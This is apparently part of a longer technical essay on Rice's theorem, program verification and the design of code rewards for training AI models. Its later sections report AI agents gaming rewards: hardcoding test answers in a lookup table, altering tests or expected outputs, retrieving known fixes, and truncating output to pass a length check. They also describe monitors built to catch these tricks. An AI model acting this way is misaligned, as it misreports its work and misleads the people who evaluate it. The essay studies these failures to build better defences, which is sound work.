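In 2024, an online collaboration settled the fifth Busy Beaver value, the first new one in over 40 years. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) presents the proof that S(5) is 47,176,870. There are tens of trillions of 5-state machines, but many differ only in the names of their states or in instructions that they never reach, so the proof covers 181,385,789 machines and determines whether each one halts. The proof assistant Coq checked the whole argument. Anyone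 can now find out whether a 5-state machine halts by running it for about 47 million steps, which takes an ordinary computer about a second.

The sixth value was still unknown in late November 2026, according to BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)*. One obstacle is a 6-state machine called Antihydra, which researchers found in June 2024. In effect, Antihydra starts with the number 8 and repeatedly adds half the current number, rounded down, which gives 8, 12, 18, 27, 40 and so on. It halts only if, at some point, the sequence so far contains more than twice as many odd numbers as even ones. That looks very unlikely, but nobody has proved that it never happens. The problem resembles the Collatz conjecture, an open question about repeatedly halving even numbers and replacing each odd number n with 3n + 1.

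The same difficulty applies to correctness. The program t from the proof of Rice's theorem runs another program and then sorts its input. If the other program is a simulation of Antihydra, t fits on a page, and whether it sorts every list is an open mathematical problem. A verifier that requires a proof will reject t until somebody solves the problem, and the rejection is correct if Antihydra never halts.

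Some 6-state machines do halt, but only after an extremely long time. BusyBeaverWiki gives a June 2025 lower bound of 10↑↑10↑↑10↑↑8 for S(6). Here 10↑↑8 is a tower of powers, 10^10^10 and so on, with eight 10s. Its value is the height of a second tower of 10s, whose value is the height of a third. Quanta Magazine's *Busy Beaver Hunters Reach Numbers That Overwhelm Ordinary Math* (2025) describes the numbers in this search as physically impossible to write out in standard notation.

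The earlier program u sorts every list correctly unless p stops. If p is the 6-state record holder, u is wrong, because it fails on every list with more items than p takes steps. But no computer could hold such a list, so u is correct for anyone who only wants to sort lists that fit in a computer.

For slightly larger machines, the answer can depend on which axioms we accept. theHigherGeometer (2026) quotes a report of a 192-state machine that a contributor found on November 16, 2026 with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The machine halts only if New Foundations, an alternative to the usual set theory, contains a contradiction. If New Foundations is consistent, the machine runs forever, but by Gödel's second theorem New Foundations cannot prove that it does. So a verifier that accepted only proofs in New Foundations could not complete the table for 192-state machines.

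### Time limits and inputs of fixed size

Designers can avoid undecidability altogether by asking for less. Suppose a program only has to return the right output within a time limit, on a finite set of allowed inputs, and a computer can check each output. Then this verifier is both sound and complete:

```
check(program):
    for every allowed input:
        run the program on it for at most 3 billion steps
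        if it has not finished or its output is wrong: reject
    accept
```

A checker that runs a program a finite number of times, with a limit on each run, always halts. The program must be deterministic and run in isolation, so that it behaves the same way in later use. Such a checker does not conflict with Rice's theorem, because a property that includes a time limit is not semantic.

This verifier is practical only if the number of inputs is small enough. The table is based on a fast program and a computer that tests a million inputs per second.

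| Allowed inputs | Number of cases | Time to test them all |
|---|---|---|
| One 32-bit number | 2^32, or about 4.3 billion | 72 minutes |
| Two 64-bit numbers | 2^128, or about 3.4 × 10^38 | About 10^25 years |

For a function of one 32-bit number, such as a square root routine, a designer could test every input in 72 minutes, although that is a long time to wait for one reward in training. For a function of two 64-bit numbers, a billion computers that each tested a billion inputs per second would need about 10 trillion years. Random testing can miss rare errors. If a function is wrong for exactly one pair of 64-bit numbers, a million random tests have about a 3 in 10^33 chance of finding it.

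### Does finite memory make the theorem irrelevant?

Every real computer has finite memory, which removes undecidability and could be taken to show that Rice's theorem has no practical importance. Valmari notes that everything about C++ programs would be decidable if they had only bounded memory. A deterministic machine with m bits of memory, counting everything that affects its next step, can be in at most 2^m configurations. If it runs for more than 2^m steps, it must have repeated one, and it will repeat the same cycle forever. So an algorithm can decide whether the machine halts by running it for that long.

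But the conclusion confuses what is possible with what is practical. One kilobyte of memory has 8,192 bits and therefore about 10^2466 configurations. For 16 gigabytes, the number of configurations has about 41 billion digits. Valmari describes a similar tester that runs a program for up to 9^(9^n) steps, where n is the combined length of the program and its input. When n is 2, the limit is about 10^77 steps. The tester answers "yes" if the program halts, "no" if it repeats a configuration, and "I don't know" otherwise. Valmari calls it possible in theory but unrealistic in practice.

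The proof that the halting problem is undecidable also has a finite version, which concerns cost. Suppose a checker could always tell, in under 1 billion steps, whether any given program stops within 3 billion steps. Then a programmer could write this:

```
fool(q):
    ask the checker whether q, run on q, stops within 3 billion steps
    if yes: loop forever
    otherwise: stop
```

When `fool` runs on its own text, it receives the checker's answer within 1 billion steps. If the answer is yes, `fool` loops forever, and if the answer is no, it stops well before the time limit. The checker is wrong either way, so no such checker exists. No method can predict the outcome of every long run in a third of the time the run takes.

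That result is about a single input. When there are many possible inputs, the difficulty is finding one on which the program fails. Running the program once on that input then confirms the failure. Nobody knows whether a general method could always find such an input, if one exists, in time that grows polynomially with the number of bits in the input. This is a form of the P versus NP problem.

Like undecidability, these limits concern general methods, and a particular program may be easy to check even if it has a vast number of possible inputs:

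```
larger(a, b):
    if a > b: return a
    otherwise: return b
```

The result should be one of the two numbers, and neither number should exceed it. If a > b, the function returns a, which is larger. Otherwise b is at least as large as a, and the function returns b. This argument covers all 3.4 × 10^38 pairs of 64-bit numbers, and a proof checker can confirm it in a fraction of a second.

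## How do static analysers work despite the theorem?

A static analyser works out facts about a program without running it. Programmers have used these tools for decades, often on questions that no algorithm can settle for every program, such as whether a program ever reads past the end of an array. Rice's theorem does not strictly cover this question, because the answer depends on what happens during a run and not just on the program's outputs. But the question is still undecidable, because answering it for every program would solve the halting problem. A program could run another program p on an input x and then read past the end of an array only if p halts.

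*Of compiler warnings discussions* (Cuoq, 2013) responds to people who take undecidability to mean that no tool can warn about every error of a given kind. Cuoq, who worked on the analyser Frama-C, points out that a tool could warn about every array access in the program. It would miss no array access errors, but it would be useless. Building a useful analyser means removing the false alarms, which are warnings about safe code, without losing any of the real ones. Because of undecidability, false alarms will always remain for some programs, but those may be programs that nobody wants to write.

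Designers of analysers and programming languages live with the limit in several ways, and most real tools combine two or more of them.

| What the designer does | Example | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Reject whatever the tool cannot confirm | Type checkers | Some good programs fail |
| Let the tool miss some bugs | Coverity and Infer | Some bad programs pass |
| Restrict the language | Languages in which every loop has a fixed limit | Programmers cannot write some programs, or must write them differently |
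| Require a certificate | Proof checkers | Somebody has to produce the certificate |
| Limit the search | The Linux kernel's eBPF verifier | Some good programs fail because they are too complicated |
| Check while the program runs | Array checks in Java | The program runs more slowly and may stop halfway |

### Calculating with ranges

Many sound analysers use abstract interpretation, a method that Patrick and Radhia Cousot introduced in 1977. The analyser goes through the program with a description that covers all possible values at once, instead of one input at a time. The simplest description is an interval, which gives the smallest and largest value that a variable could have. Take this program:

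```
x = a whole number from 0 to 10
y = x - x
return 1 / (y + 5)
```

The analyser starts with x in [0, 10]. To subtract one interval from another, it takes the smallest possible result, 0 − 10, and the largest, 10 − 0, so it puts y in [−10, 10] and y + 5 in [−5, 15]. The second interval contains 0, so the analyser warns that the last line may divide by zero. The warning is a false alarm, because y is always 0 and the program always returns 1/5.

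The subtraction rule lost information by treating the two copies of x as if they could have different values, but the answer is still sound because [−10, 10] contains the only value that y can take. Every rule in the analyser may produce an interval that is too wide, but never one that leaves out a possible value. If the last line were 1 / (y + 11), the analyser would put the divisor in [1, 21] and confirm that the division is safe for every x, even though its interval for y is far too wide.

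To remove the false alarm, the analyser has to track how variables relate to each other. If it stores the expression x − x along with the interval, it can simplify the expression to 0. The same idea works when the program copies x into z and calculates y = x − z. Intervals alone again give [−10, 10], but an analyser that has recorded z = x can conclude that y is 0 and y + 5 is 5. More powerful analysers record inequalities between several variables, which takes more time and memory. The theorem of Cousot and colleagues described earlier implies that no choice of which relations to record removes every false alarm.

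Loops need another technique, because an analyser that followed a loop round by round might never finish:

```
i = 0
while i < 100:
    i = i + 1
```

Each time the program reaches the loop's condition, the interval for i grows, from [0, 0] to [0, 1] to [0, 2] and so on. After a few rounds, the analyser replaces the growing upper limit with infinity, a step called widening. It then checks whether the claim "i is at least 0" still holds after another round. It does, so the claim is a loop invariant.

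Now the analyser can tighten the result. Inside the loop, i is at most 99, so after the addition it is at most 100. The interval at the condition is therefore [0, 100]. The loop ends only when i is at least 100, so afterwards i is exactly 100. Widening ensures that the analysis always finishes, even for a program that runs forever, but it leaves some intervals wider than necessary.

The method also works when nobody can predict the input. Cuoq gives the example of a C program that reads a character from the user and uses it as a position in an array of five items. Frama-C allows for every possible input, reports that the position could be anything from −1 to 255, and warns, in this case correctly, that it may fall outside the array.

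The number of false alarms varied widely across real programs. Cuoq reports none for the reference version of Skein, a cryptographic function, and a few for the compression program QuickLZ, where the analysis also found a real bug. An unfinished analysis of another compression program, Zlib, had produced plenty of false alarms and one extremely minor problem.

### Airbus flight-control software

The best-known success of abstract interpretation is Astrée, an analyser that the Cousots and their colleagues built in Paris for safety-critical C programs. In November 2003 it proved that the main flight-control software of the Airbus A340 contains no run-time errors, such as divisions by zero, numerical overflows or invalid array accesses. The analysis of the program's 132,000 lines of C took 1 hour and 20 minutes on an ordinary computer and produced no false alarms.

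Achieving this result took a lot of work on this particular kind of program. The team first tried a more general analyser on software from the same family, and it produced about 1,200 false alarms. They looked for the causes and added new kinds of description until 11 were left.

For example, flight-control software contains many digital filters, which smooth a signal by calculating each new value from the last two. If the analyser tracks a separate interval for each value, the intervals keep growing from step to step, although the real values stay within limits. If it instead treats the last two values as a point on a plane, it can show that the point always stays inside a certain ellipse, which gives firm limits on both values.

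Airbus's programming style also helped, because the programs Astrée was built for avoid two of the hardest things to analyse, recursion and requesting new memory while running.

Astrée proved that the program had no run-time errors, which is a much narrower property than correctness. A program that held the rudder still for the entire flight could also have no run-time errors.

### Programs that a compiler refuses

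A type checker is a static analyser built into a programming language. It sorts values into types, such as numbers and text, and refuses to compile a program that might mix them up. Many type checkers would reject this:

```
if 2 > 1: n = 5
otherwise: n = "five"
return n + 1
```

The program would always return 6, because 2 is greater than 1. But the checker does not work out which branch will run. It requires both branches to give n the same type, so it rejects the program.

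Type checking avoids undecidability by testing a different property. Whether a program ever adds a number to a piece of text is undecidable, but whether it follows the typing rules is decidable in most languages, because that depends on the program's text. The language's designer chooses the rules so that any program that follows them is free of the error, and accepts that some error-free programs break the rules.

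Rust applies the same approach to memory. Its borrow checker requires that while an active reference can be used to change a piece of data, no other active reference gives access to that data. This prevents a large class of bugs in which one part of a program changes or deletes something that another part is still using. Suppose a program takes a reference for changing item 0 of a list and another for changing item 1, and then uses both. This is harmless because the two items do not overlap, but the borrow checker rejects it because it does not track positions in a list and treats both references as references to the whole list.

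Rust programmers get around this by calling a library function, `split_at_mut`, that divides the list into two separate parts, and then taking one item from each. The function itself contains a block marked "unsafe", in which Rust permits operations that the compiler cannot check. The borrow checker could not show that the two parts never overlap, so the library's developers had to convince themselves of it. They only had to do this once, and every other programmer can reuse the function.

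### Untrusted programs in the Linux kernel

Type checkers mostly protect programmers from their own mistakes. The Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, contains an analyser with a harder job. A system called eBPF lets people load small programs into the kernel, for example to filter network traffic. A faulty program there could crash the machine or expose its memory, so the kernel first runs each one through a verifier, which *Proof-Carrying Verification for eBPF* (Fink, 2026) describes as the security boundary. The verifier must decide, within strict limits on time and memory, whether a program from an untrusted source uses memory safely and always stops.

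A code reward is in a similar position, since it cannot choose which programs it receives either. People have also argued that Rice's theorem matters in this case. In *Limitations and Evolution*, a comment on the Linux news site LWN, iabervon (2006) says that the theorem is no great problem for tools that check a programmer's work, but is an issue for anyone who wants to run every requested program that breaks no rules. The developers of eBPF gave up that goal. Their verifier rejects any program it cannot confirm is safe, including any it has not finished checking after processing a million instructions.

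The verifier tracks an interval for each register, which is a small storage slot in the processor, and also records which of its bits have a known value. It has the same weakness as the interval analyser in the earlier example. Sun (2025), in *bpf*, a proposed set of changes to the kernel, shows a safe program that the verifier rejects. In simplified form, it is:

```
w = a random 32-bit number
w = -1 if w is negative, otherwise 0
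w = w AND -134
if w is negative and w equals -136: read an unset register
```

The AND operation keeps a 1 only in positions where both numbers have a 1. In binary, −1 is all 1s and 0 is all 0s, so after the third line w is either −134 or 0. It can never be −136, so the program never reads the unset register. But the verifier treats the bits of w as independent, although they all come from the same choice between −1 and 0. It cannot rule out −136, which differs from −134 in a single bit. It then examines a path that no run can take, finds the forbidden read there, and rejects the program.

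Such rejections slow programmers down. Wu, Feng and colleagues, who built an alternative verification system called VEP, note that developers often have to change a program repeatedly before an eBPF verifier accepts it. Zheng, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Bridging the Diagnostic Gap in eBPF Verifier Rejections*, reproduced 235 rejections and studied the error messages. The messages show where the verifier stopped, but the cause is often earlier, where the verifier lost a fact it needed later.

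The verifier has also accepted dangerous programs, which is worse. In March 2020, Manfred Paul used an error in how the verifier calculated ranges for 32-bit operations to gain full control of a Linux machine at a hacking contest. Abstract interpretation is sound, but the programmers had got one of the verifier's rules wrong. Many versions of Linux now let only privileged users load eBPF programs.

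Automated proof can help check a static analyser's own rules. Shachnai, Vishwanathan and colleagues (2024) spent four years verifying the part of the eBPF verifier that tracks values. They found that some of its rules are unsound in isolation, but that a later step shared by all the rules corrects the errors. The verifier's soundness therefore depends on how its parts work together, so changing any one of them is risky.

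### Adding proofs to the kernel

A more precise verifier would reject fewer safe programs, but it would also be larger and more likely to contain errors. Sun's changes, which implement the research paper *Prove It to the Kernel*, avoid this by having the kernel check proofs that it did not have to find. When the verifier is about to reject a program, the following happens:

1. The verifier goes back to the start of the relevant stretch of code and writes down exactly what each instruction there calculates, without rounding anything off to an interval.
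2. It turns this into a precise logical claim that would let the analysis continue, such as "no run can reach this point".
3. It sends the claim to a program outside the kernel, which searches for a proof with a powerful solver. If the search fails, the rejection stands.
4. A small checker inside the kernel goes through the proof step by step. If every step is valid, the verifier continues from where it stopped.

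The solver found a 715-step proof for the program with −134 and −136, and the kernel accepted it. The solver may have over 500,000 lines of code, but the kernel does not rely on it being correct, because the checker, which has about 5,000 lines and 50 rules, rejects any invalid proof.

In Sun's tests, the new system accepted 403 of the 512 programs (79%) that the old verifier had rejected. The proofs ranged from 168 bytes to 8.4 megabytes, and the checker took at most about three seconds on the largest. The search for proofs ran outside the kernel, which only had to check them, a task that takes little computation and a predictable amount of time.

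Fink and colleagues are trying to go further by moving nearly all of the reasoning out of the kernel. Whoever submits a program also submits its loop invariants. For a loop that reads a network packet, an invariant might describe how the loop's counter relates to the end of the packet. The kernel then only has to check the invariant, as in the earlier doubling example, and confirm that it implies that every memory access is safe. Their prototype handles only some eBPF programs so far, and early results suggest that the approach works particularly well for larger ones, where the present verifier explores many paths. It is still difficult to define exactly what "safe" means for everything an eBPF program can do, and to keep that definition up to date as the kernel changes.

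### Proving that programs stop

Some tools prove termination automatically, even though it is the original undecidable problem. In their 2011 article *Proving Program Termination*, Byron Cook, Andreas Podelski and Andrey Rybalchenko, who helped to create this field, argue that many people have drawn too strong a conclusion from the halting problem. It is still possible to build a tool that may answer "unknown", and the challenge is to make that answer rare enough for the tool to be useful.

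The countdown loop described earlier stops because a single number keeps falling and cannot go below 0. Termination provers look for such quantities, but sometimes one is not enough:

```
while x > 0 and y > 0:
    the user chooses one of these:
        x = x - 1, and y = any whole number the user types
        y = y - 1
```

This loop always ends, though nobody can predict how many rounds it will take, since the user can type a number as large as they like. The variable x never rises and can fall only a limited number of times before it reaches 0. Between two falls of x, y falls by 1 in every round, so the number of rounds between them is limited too.

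Cook, Podelski and Rybalchenko describe a method in which a tool combines several simple quantities like x and y. The tool has to show that for any two rounds, however far apart, at least one quantity is lower in the later round. In this loop, x is either lower or unchanged, and y is lower whenever x is unchanged. A theorem from combinatorics then guarantees that the loop stops.

Comparing each round only with the next would not be enough. Suppose a different loop alternated between lowering x while raising y and lowering y while raising x. One of them would fall in every round, but after two rounds both would be back at their starting values, and the loop could run forever.

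Cook and colleagues at Microsoft built these ideas into a tool called Terminator, which they used to look for endless loops in Windows device drivers. Such tools still fail on some short programs. For example, a loop based on the Collatz conjecture should get the answer "unknown", since nobody has proved that it always stops.

### Tools that miss bugs on purpose

Some of the most widely used analysers are unsound by design. Coverity, a commercial tool that grew out of research at Stanford University, looks for likely bugs in large programs and makes no promise to find them all. Its developers reported in 2010 that once more than about 30% of the warnings were false, programmers began to ignore the tool, including its correct warnings. The developers therefore usually chose to reduce false alarms, even when that meant finding fewer bugs.

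Facebook's engineers had a similar experience with Infer, an analyser the company runs on its own code. They first gave programmers lists of bugs it had found in existing code, and almost nobody fixed them, although the engineers believed that fewer than 20% of the reports were false. When Infer instead reported problems while a programmer was still working on the change that caused them, programmers fixed over 70%. How useful a bug-finder is therefore depends heavily on how programmers respond to its reports, which Rice's theorem does not address.

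Even analysers that aim for soundness usually make exceptions. Kalhauge quotes *In Defense of Soundiness*, a 2015 statement by a group of researchers, which says that "virtually all published" whole-program analyses are unsound for some common language features. For instance, many languages let a program build code as text and then run it. A sound analyser would have to assume that this code could do almost anything, which would cause so many false alarms that the analysis would be useless for the rest of the program. So most analysers ignore such features or make optimistic assumptions about them. *In Defense of Soundiness* calls analysers "soundy" if they are sound apart from a few such features, and asks researchers to state openly which features their tools do not handle soundly.

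These reasons do not apply well to code rewards. A policy will not stop using an analyser because of false alarms, although they do reduce coverage. A missed bug leaves Coverity's customers no worse off than having no tool, but it becomes a false accept if the reward treats the absence of warnings as proof of correctness. The exceptions in a "soundy" analyser are a particular concern, because a policy could learn to put its mistakes in the features that the analyser ignores. A designer can prevent this by rejecting any program that uses those features.

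### From one kernel to 123 libraries

For a long time, the work of writing proofs limited how much software anybody verified. The usual example is seL4, a small operating-system kernel whose developers proved that it does what its specification requires. According to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025), the proof for the kernel's 8,700 lines of C took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines, or 23 lines of proof for each line of code. Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025) gives a ratio of 8 to 1 for CompCert, a compiler with a proof of correctness. Dafny is a language that finds many proofs automatically, but its users often have to add loop invariants and other hints, and most programmers have never learned how.

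Language models have changed how much work this takes. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports a project with the company Theorem in which the AI model Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the work took a few weeks. The libraries already had fuzz tests, small programs that feed random inputs to a library to see whether it crashes. The project turned what those tests check into formal statements. Claude wrote proofs of the statements, and the proof checker Rocq (formerly Coq) checked them.

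Each proof covers one of 239 test programs and establishes that it exits normally for every input smaller than 64 megabytes, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. There are more than 10^150,000,000 such inputs, so no amount of testing could have shown this. The guarantee applies to the compiled program under these conditions:

- The program is compiled for RISC-V, a type of processor, and includes all the library code it needs.
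- It does only one thing at a time, with no parallel threads.
- It has a fixed amount of memory.
- The processor and the Linux operating system behave as the project's formal models of them describe.

The proofs are far longer than seL4's. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian-language news report, gives a total of about 180 million lines, or roughly 600,000 lines for a compiled program of 18,000 instructions. They are too long for a person to read, but Rocq checks every step. People still have to read the statement that each proof establishes and the models of the processor and operating system. *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026) argues that these parts are still large and hard to check, although working with compiled programs removes the need to trust the compiler. Keles would like people to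 name the properties proved instead of calling software "formally verified".

The comparison with seL4 needs some care, because the seL4 proof shows that the kernel behaves correctly, whereas most of the new proofs show only that a program does not crash. A compression library that always returned an empty file would pass. The 20 person-years also include time spent developing tools and methods that later projects could reuse. Still, the difference between 20 person-years for one kernel and a few weeks for 123 libraries is too large for these points to explain fully.

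EconoTimes reports that Anthropic is also publishing specifications for programs that it could not prove safe. Claude had to repair some other programs before they could be proved safe. OpenNET reports that the model found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzz testing had missed, including a memory error in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files.

Some of the work went beyond crashes. According to OpenNET, Claude proved that the Linux kernel's implementation of the zlib compression format follows the published standard. It also wrote an interpreter for part of Python and proved that the interpreter follows a formal description of how the language behaves. On 1.7 million randomly generated programs, its results matched those of the standard Python interpreter, which it was meant to imitate, 99.95% of the time. The two differed on roughly 850 programs, which were known special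 cases, even though the proof was valid.

### Asking for code that is easy to check

The designers of Rust and eBPF require programs to be both safe and easy for their tools to confirm as safe, rather than trying to recognise every safe program. They leave it to programmers to write such programs. The designer of a code reward can likewise require a policy to write programs that are safe and easy to check. In the comment quoted earlier, iabervon supports this approach by arguing that, in ordinary programming, needing a lot of analysis to show that a program is free of a certain error is already a defect, because the next person to change the program will probably break it.

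Another reader, nix, objects that checkers have to give up on ordinary code too, not only on contrived examples. iabervon replies that this happens because the tools often do not support the kinds of reasoning that programmers use. A programmer may explain in a comment why some code is safe, but the checker cannot read the comment and would take too long to rediscover the reason. The remedy is to let programmers state the reason in a form that the tool can check, as they do with the kernel's proof system and with loop invariants in Dafny.

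The drawback of this requirement is that it causes programs to be rejected. Even with proofs, 109 of Sun's 512 programs failed. A programmer whose program fails can read the error message and try again, but a policy usually receives only a reward of 0. Giving the policy the verifier's message might help, although the eBPF study suggests that these messages often point to the wrong place.

Verification can also slow down both training and the programs it produces. Astrée's 80 minutes were acceptable for an aircraft, but a training run may need millions of verdicts, so the verifier has to be fast or the policy has to supply a certificate. If a clever algorithm is hard to verify and a slower, simple one is easy, rewarding only verified programs encourages the policy to write the simple one. Run-time checks also slow programs down, and they are only a partial solution, since a program that stops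 safely halfway through has not completed its task.

The effect on style may be the easiest to accept. Programs become more explicit, with invariants written out, fewer shortcuts and no language features that the verifier cannot handle. Human programmers often complain about such rules, but a policy can learn them as long as it sometimes writes a program that the verifier accepts.

Programmers can also bypass an analyser's checks, which a policy should not be able to do. If the borrow checker rejects code that a Rust programmer is sure about, they can rewrite it using unsafe code and take responsibility for its safety. Proof languages have similar commands that assume a statement without proving it. If a code reward allowed these commands, the policy could earn the reward by assuming that its program is correct, so the verifier has to reject every program that uses one.

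## What gets test-based code rewards hacked in practice?

By Rice's theorem, no algorithm can correctly decide, for every program, whether it meets its specification. Even an oracle that could decide this would prevent only some of the known failures of code rewards, so undecidability does not fully explain why policies hack them. The oracle would still reward a policy for copying somebody else's fix, or for meeting a specification that leaves out something the user wanted. Many of the failures it would prevent also have simpler remedies, such as another test or a file that the policy cannot edit.

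Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on RLOps for Large Language Models*, divide the upkeep of executable checks into execution reliability, specification adequacy and verifier integrity. Most known hacks involve failures of the last two, where the tests check too little or the policy can get around them.

### The odds of passing by luck

Suppose a program gives a wrong output on a fraction e of the allowed inputs, and a designer picks k test inputs at random. Each test misses the error with probability 1 − e. The picks are independent, so the program passes all k tests with this probability:

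> (1 − e)^k

For e = 0.0001 and k = 1,000, the result is about 0.905. A program that fails on one input in 10,000 therefore passes 1,000 random tests about 90% of the time, and a designer would need about 30,000 tests to have a 95% chance of catching it. Many suites are far smaller. According to *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, the original tests for the MBPP problems average 3.1 per task, and the extended suite averages 105.4. A program that is wrong on 1% of inputs would pass 3 random tests 97% of the time and 105 random tests 35% of the time. (Programmers can do better than random by choosing awkward cases on purpose.)

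The formula applies equally to a function of one 32-bit number, which a computer could test on every input, so the calculation does not depend on undecidability.

The formula also assumes that the tests are independent of the program, and training breaks that assumption. Most code rewards use the same tests for every attempt, so a wrong program that passes once earns the full reward every time. If the designer drew new tests for each attempt, a wrong program's average reward would be (1 − e)^k, which is lower for programs with more errors.

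A policy can also fit its programs to the tests. A program that stores the expected answers and returns nonsense for everything else is wrong on nearly every input, so the formula gives it almost no chance of passing, but it always passes. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that was supposed to build a compiler and instead wrote 2,900 lines that look up the test inputs in a table.

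That agent could see the tests, but feedback from the reward can be enough to find a hack. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (Ray, 2026) searched a fixed pool of answer templates for one that a deliberately faulty checker of maths answers would wrongly accept. The search found one within two tries in 94 of 100 runs, and within four tries in all of them. The pool contained many such templates, so the experiment demonstrates the mechanism but doesn't show how long a real policy would take to find a hack.

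Ray also built a faulty checker for code, which accepted 55.7% of wrong programs. One of its bugs counted printed text as a correct result. In a step-by-step repair, requiring the function to return the right value cut false accepts from 55 in 100 to 26, and adding hidden tests removed the rest. Ray planted these bugs, so the figures don't measure how common such bugs are.

### What audits of test suites have found

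*Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) measures how often real test suites accept wrong programs. Rajan asked a language model to write incorrect fixes that would pass the tests for 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of repairs to real Python projects. The model succeeded on 11 tasks (22.4%). An earlier version of the audit counted 14, but on three of those the only passing patches contained the correct fix. A stronger model succeeded on 57.8% of the tasks when it could see part of the correct fix, and on 32.0% when it could not.

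These figures show that wrong programs can pass, but not that policies write them, so Rajan also checked attempts in public training data that had already earned a reward. At least 324 of 5,016 attempts in SWE-smith were wrong (6.5%), as were at least 9 of 384 in a newer set from NVIDIA (2.3%). For 299 of these 333 wrong fixes, Rajan's pipeline produced a test that the correct fix passes and the wrong one fails.

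Another audit, *TESTJACK* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), found a much higher rate among 4,487 programs that leading models had written and that had passed the tests in one of five benchmarks. For each program, an AI agent listed the requirements in the task description and wrote tests for those the program might have missed. It kept only tests that the reference solution passed, and a second agent checked that each test covered something the task requires. By this standard, 1,545 of the programs (34.4%) were wrong. Counting them as failures lowered the overall success rate from 50.6% to 33.2%.

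Some of these programs were clearly written for the tests. In one task, the tests compared only the lengths of two compressed files, and the model's program cut the end off one to shorten it, which left a file that nobody could decompress. Others contained ordinary mistakes. One program wrote new values into a list correctly unless the values came from that same list, a case the tests omitted.

The two audits reached very different results on a benchmark called DeepSWE. Yao and colleagues rejected 43.5% of its passing programs, while Rajan confirmed only 12 of 1,344 (0.9%) as wrong. Much of the difference may come from how each audit defined a wrong program. In Rajan's tests, 542 of the programs (40%) behaved differently from the reference solution on a stated requirement, which is close to Yao's figure. But Rajan counted a program as wrong only if two models agreed that it was and a stricter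 review confirmed it, and most of the 542 did not pass both steps. The audits also covered different models and attempts, and both relied on AI judges. Rajan's figure is a lower bound, and Yao's may include differences that few users would care about.

Ordinary tests exposed these errors, though a correctness oracle would also have rejected every incorrect program. Each of Yao's 1,545 rejections rests on a test that finishes, and the benchmark could have included that test if its designers had thought of it. Rice's theorem explains why no finite list of such tests will be enough for every program, but not why a particular suite omitted a particular case.

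Adding tests has its own risks. Most of the repair tests that a language model wrote for Rajan rejected the correct fix. An AI judge reported that new tests had closed the loophole in 7 of 8 hackable tasks, but running the tests confirmed this for only one.

*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* examined how weak test suites affect training. Before training, it sampled 16 programs per task to find tasks whose tests accepted programs that a longer suite rejected. On those tasks, 45.9% of the programs rewarded during training failed the longer suite, compared with 2.1% on the others. Only about half of such failures were actually wrong code, and faulty tests in the longer suite explain some of the rest. Untrained models already made the same kinds of error, so training seems to have kept existing mistakes rather than taught new ones. The models were small, with at most 1.5 billion parameters.

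### Altered tests and copied fixes

An agent that repairs real software can write code, run commands, read the project's files and sometimes search the internet. In *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen Team reviewed attempts by one of its models on training tasks and recorded behaviours that might earn a reward without an honest repair. The model passed 60.0% of the time overall.

| Behaviour | Share of attempts | Pass rate when it occurred |
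|---|---|---|
| Fitting the program to visible tests | 30.0% | 51.6% |
| Searching the project's history for the fix | 21.1% | 56.6% |
| Choosing a patch by reasoning about the grader | 8.8% | 56.4% |
| Altering the test set-up | 8.3% | 41.5% |
| Looking for information about the fix elsewhere | 7.0% | 61.7% |
| Retrieving the fix itself | 4.3% | 72.3% |
| Altering tests or expected outputs | 3.7% | 47.3% |

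Only the two kinds of outside search were associated with an above-average pass rate. The team had already removed later changes from the projects' histories and cut off internet access for tasks that did not need it, which probably made the other behaviours less rewarding. Those behaviours might still have helped, because an agent may alter tests mainly when it cannot solve a task, and then its pass rate would be low even if altering tests helped. All the correlations with success were weak, between −0.113 and +0.054. Some of the behaviour may also have been innocent, since the team's example of altering tests is an agent that added a new test file to reproduce a bug.

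A correctness oracle would still reward a copied fix if the fix is correct. It would stop an agent from gaining by altering tests only if the agent could not alter the oracle or its verdict. A designer who can protect an oracle like this can protect ordinary tests too. When Rajan asked a model to attack the grading set-up of Terminal-Bench 4.1, a benchmark of command-line tasks, every attack on the test runner, the reward file or the output files failed.

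Hacking also occurs when correctness is easy to compute. In two experiments, the cause was the model's access to its tests. In *Countdown-Code*, the experimenters could accurately measure the true reward, mathematical correctness, but the model was rewarded for passing tests it could manipulate. When as little as 1% of the examples used for earlier training contained hacks, models learned to hack, and the hacking returned during reinforcement learning. *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions* induced hacking in a small model by letting it overwrite its tests.

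To reduce hacking, the Qwen Team monitored how the agent worked during training. A monitor checks the record of each attempt, including commands, network use and edited files, for suspicious patterns, and the training algorithm reduces the reward if the monitor finds one. After each stage of training, an AI reviewer looks through recent attempts for new tricks and adds them to the monitor's list of patterns. Averaged over three benchmarks, the share of attempts that passed the tests but triggered the monitor was 28.57% for the model trained without monitoring and 0.56% for the model trained with it. The share that passed without triggering the monitor rose from 40.22% to 60.53%. The total pass rate, which is the sum of the two shares, fell from 68.8% to 61.1%, so the model that hacked more scored higher on the tests alone.

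The Qwen Team credits this result to the monitor and a filter that removes bad tasks, but the comparison is between training with and without the monitor. The same monitor also scored the results, so a model that had learned tricks the monitor misses would appear not to be hacking. The fall to 0.56% is therefore good evidence that the known tricks became rare, but weaker evidence about hacking in general.

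### Requirements that nobody wrote down

Suppose a designer specifies sorting with one rule, that the output must be in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this specification, so an oracle would accept it and the policy would earn a full reward. The designer has to notice the missing rule, that the output must contain the same items as the input. The earlier chore scheduler had the same kind of gap, and proof-based rewards can have it too if the policy can weaken the statement it has to prove.

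As with the scheduler, Rice's theorem does not address this gap. It applies only once somebody has chosen the property to check, and even a method for deciding whether any program halts would not determine what the user wanted.

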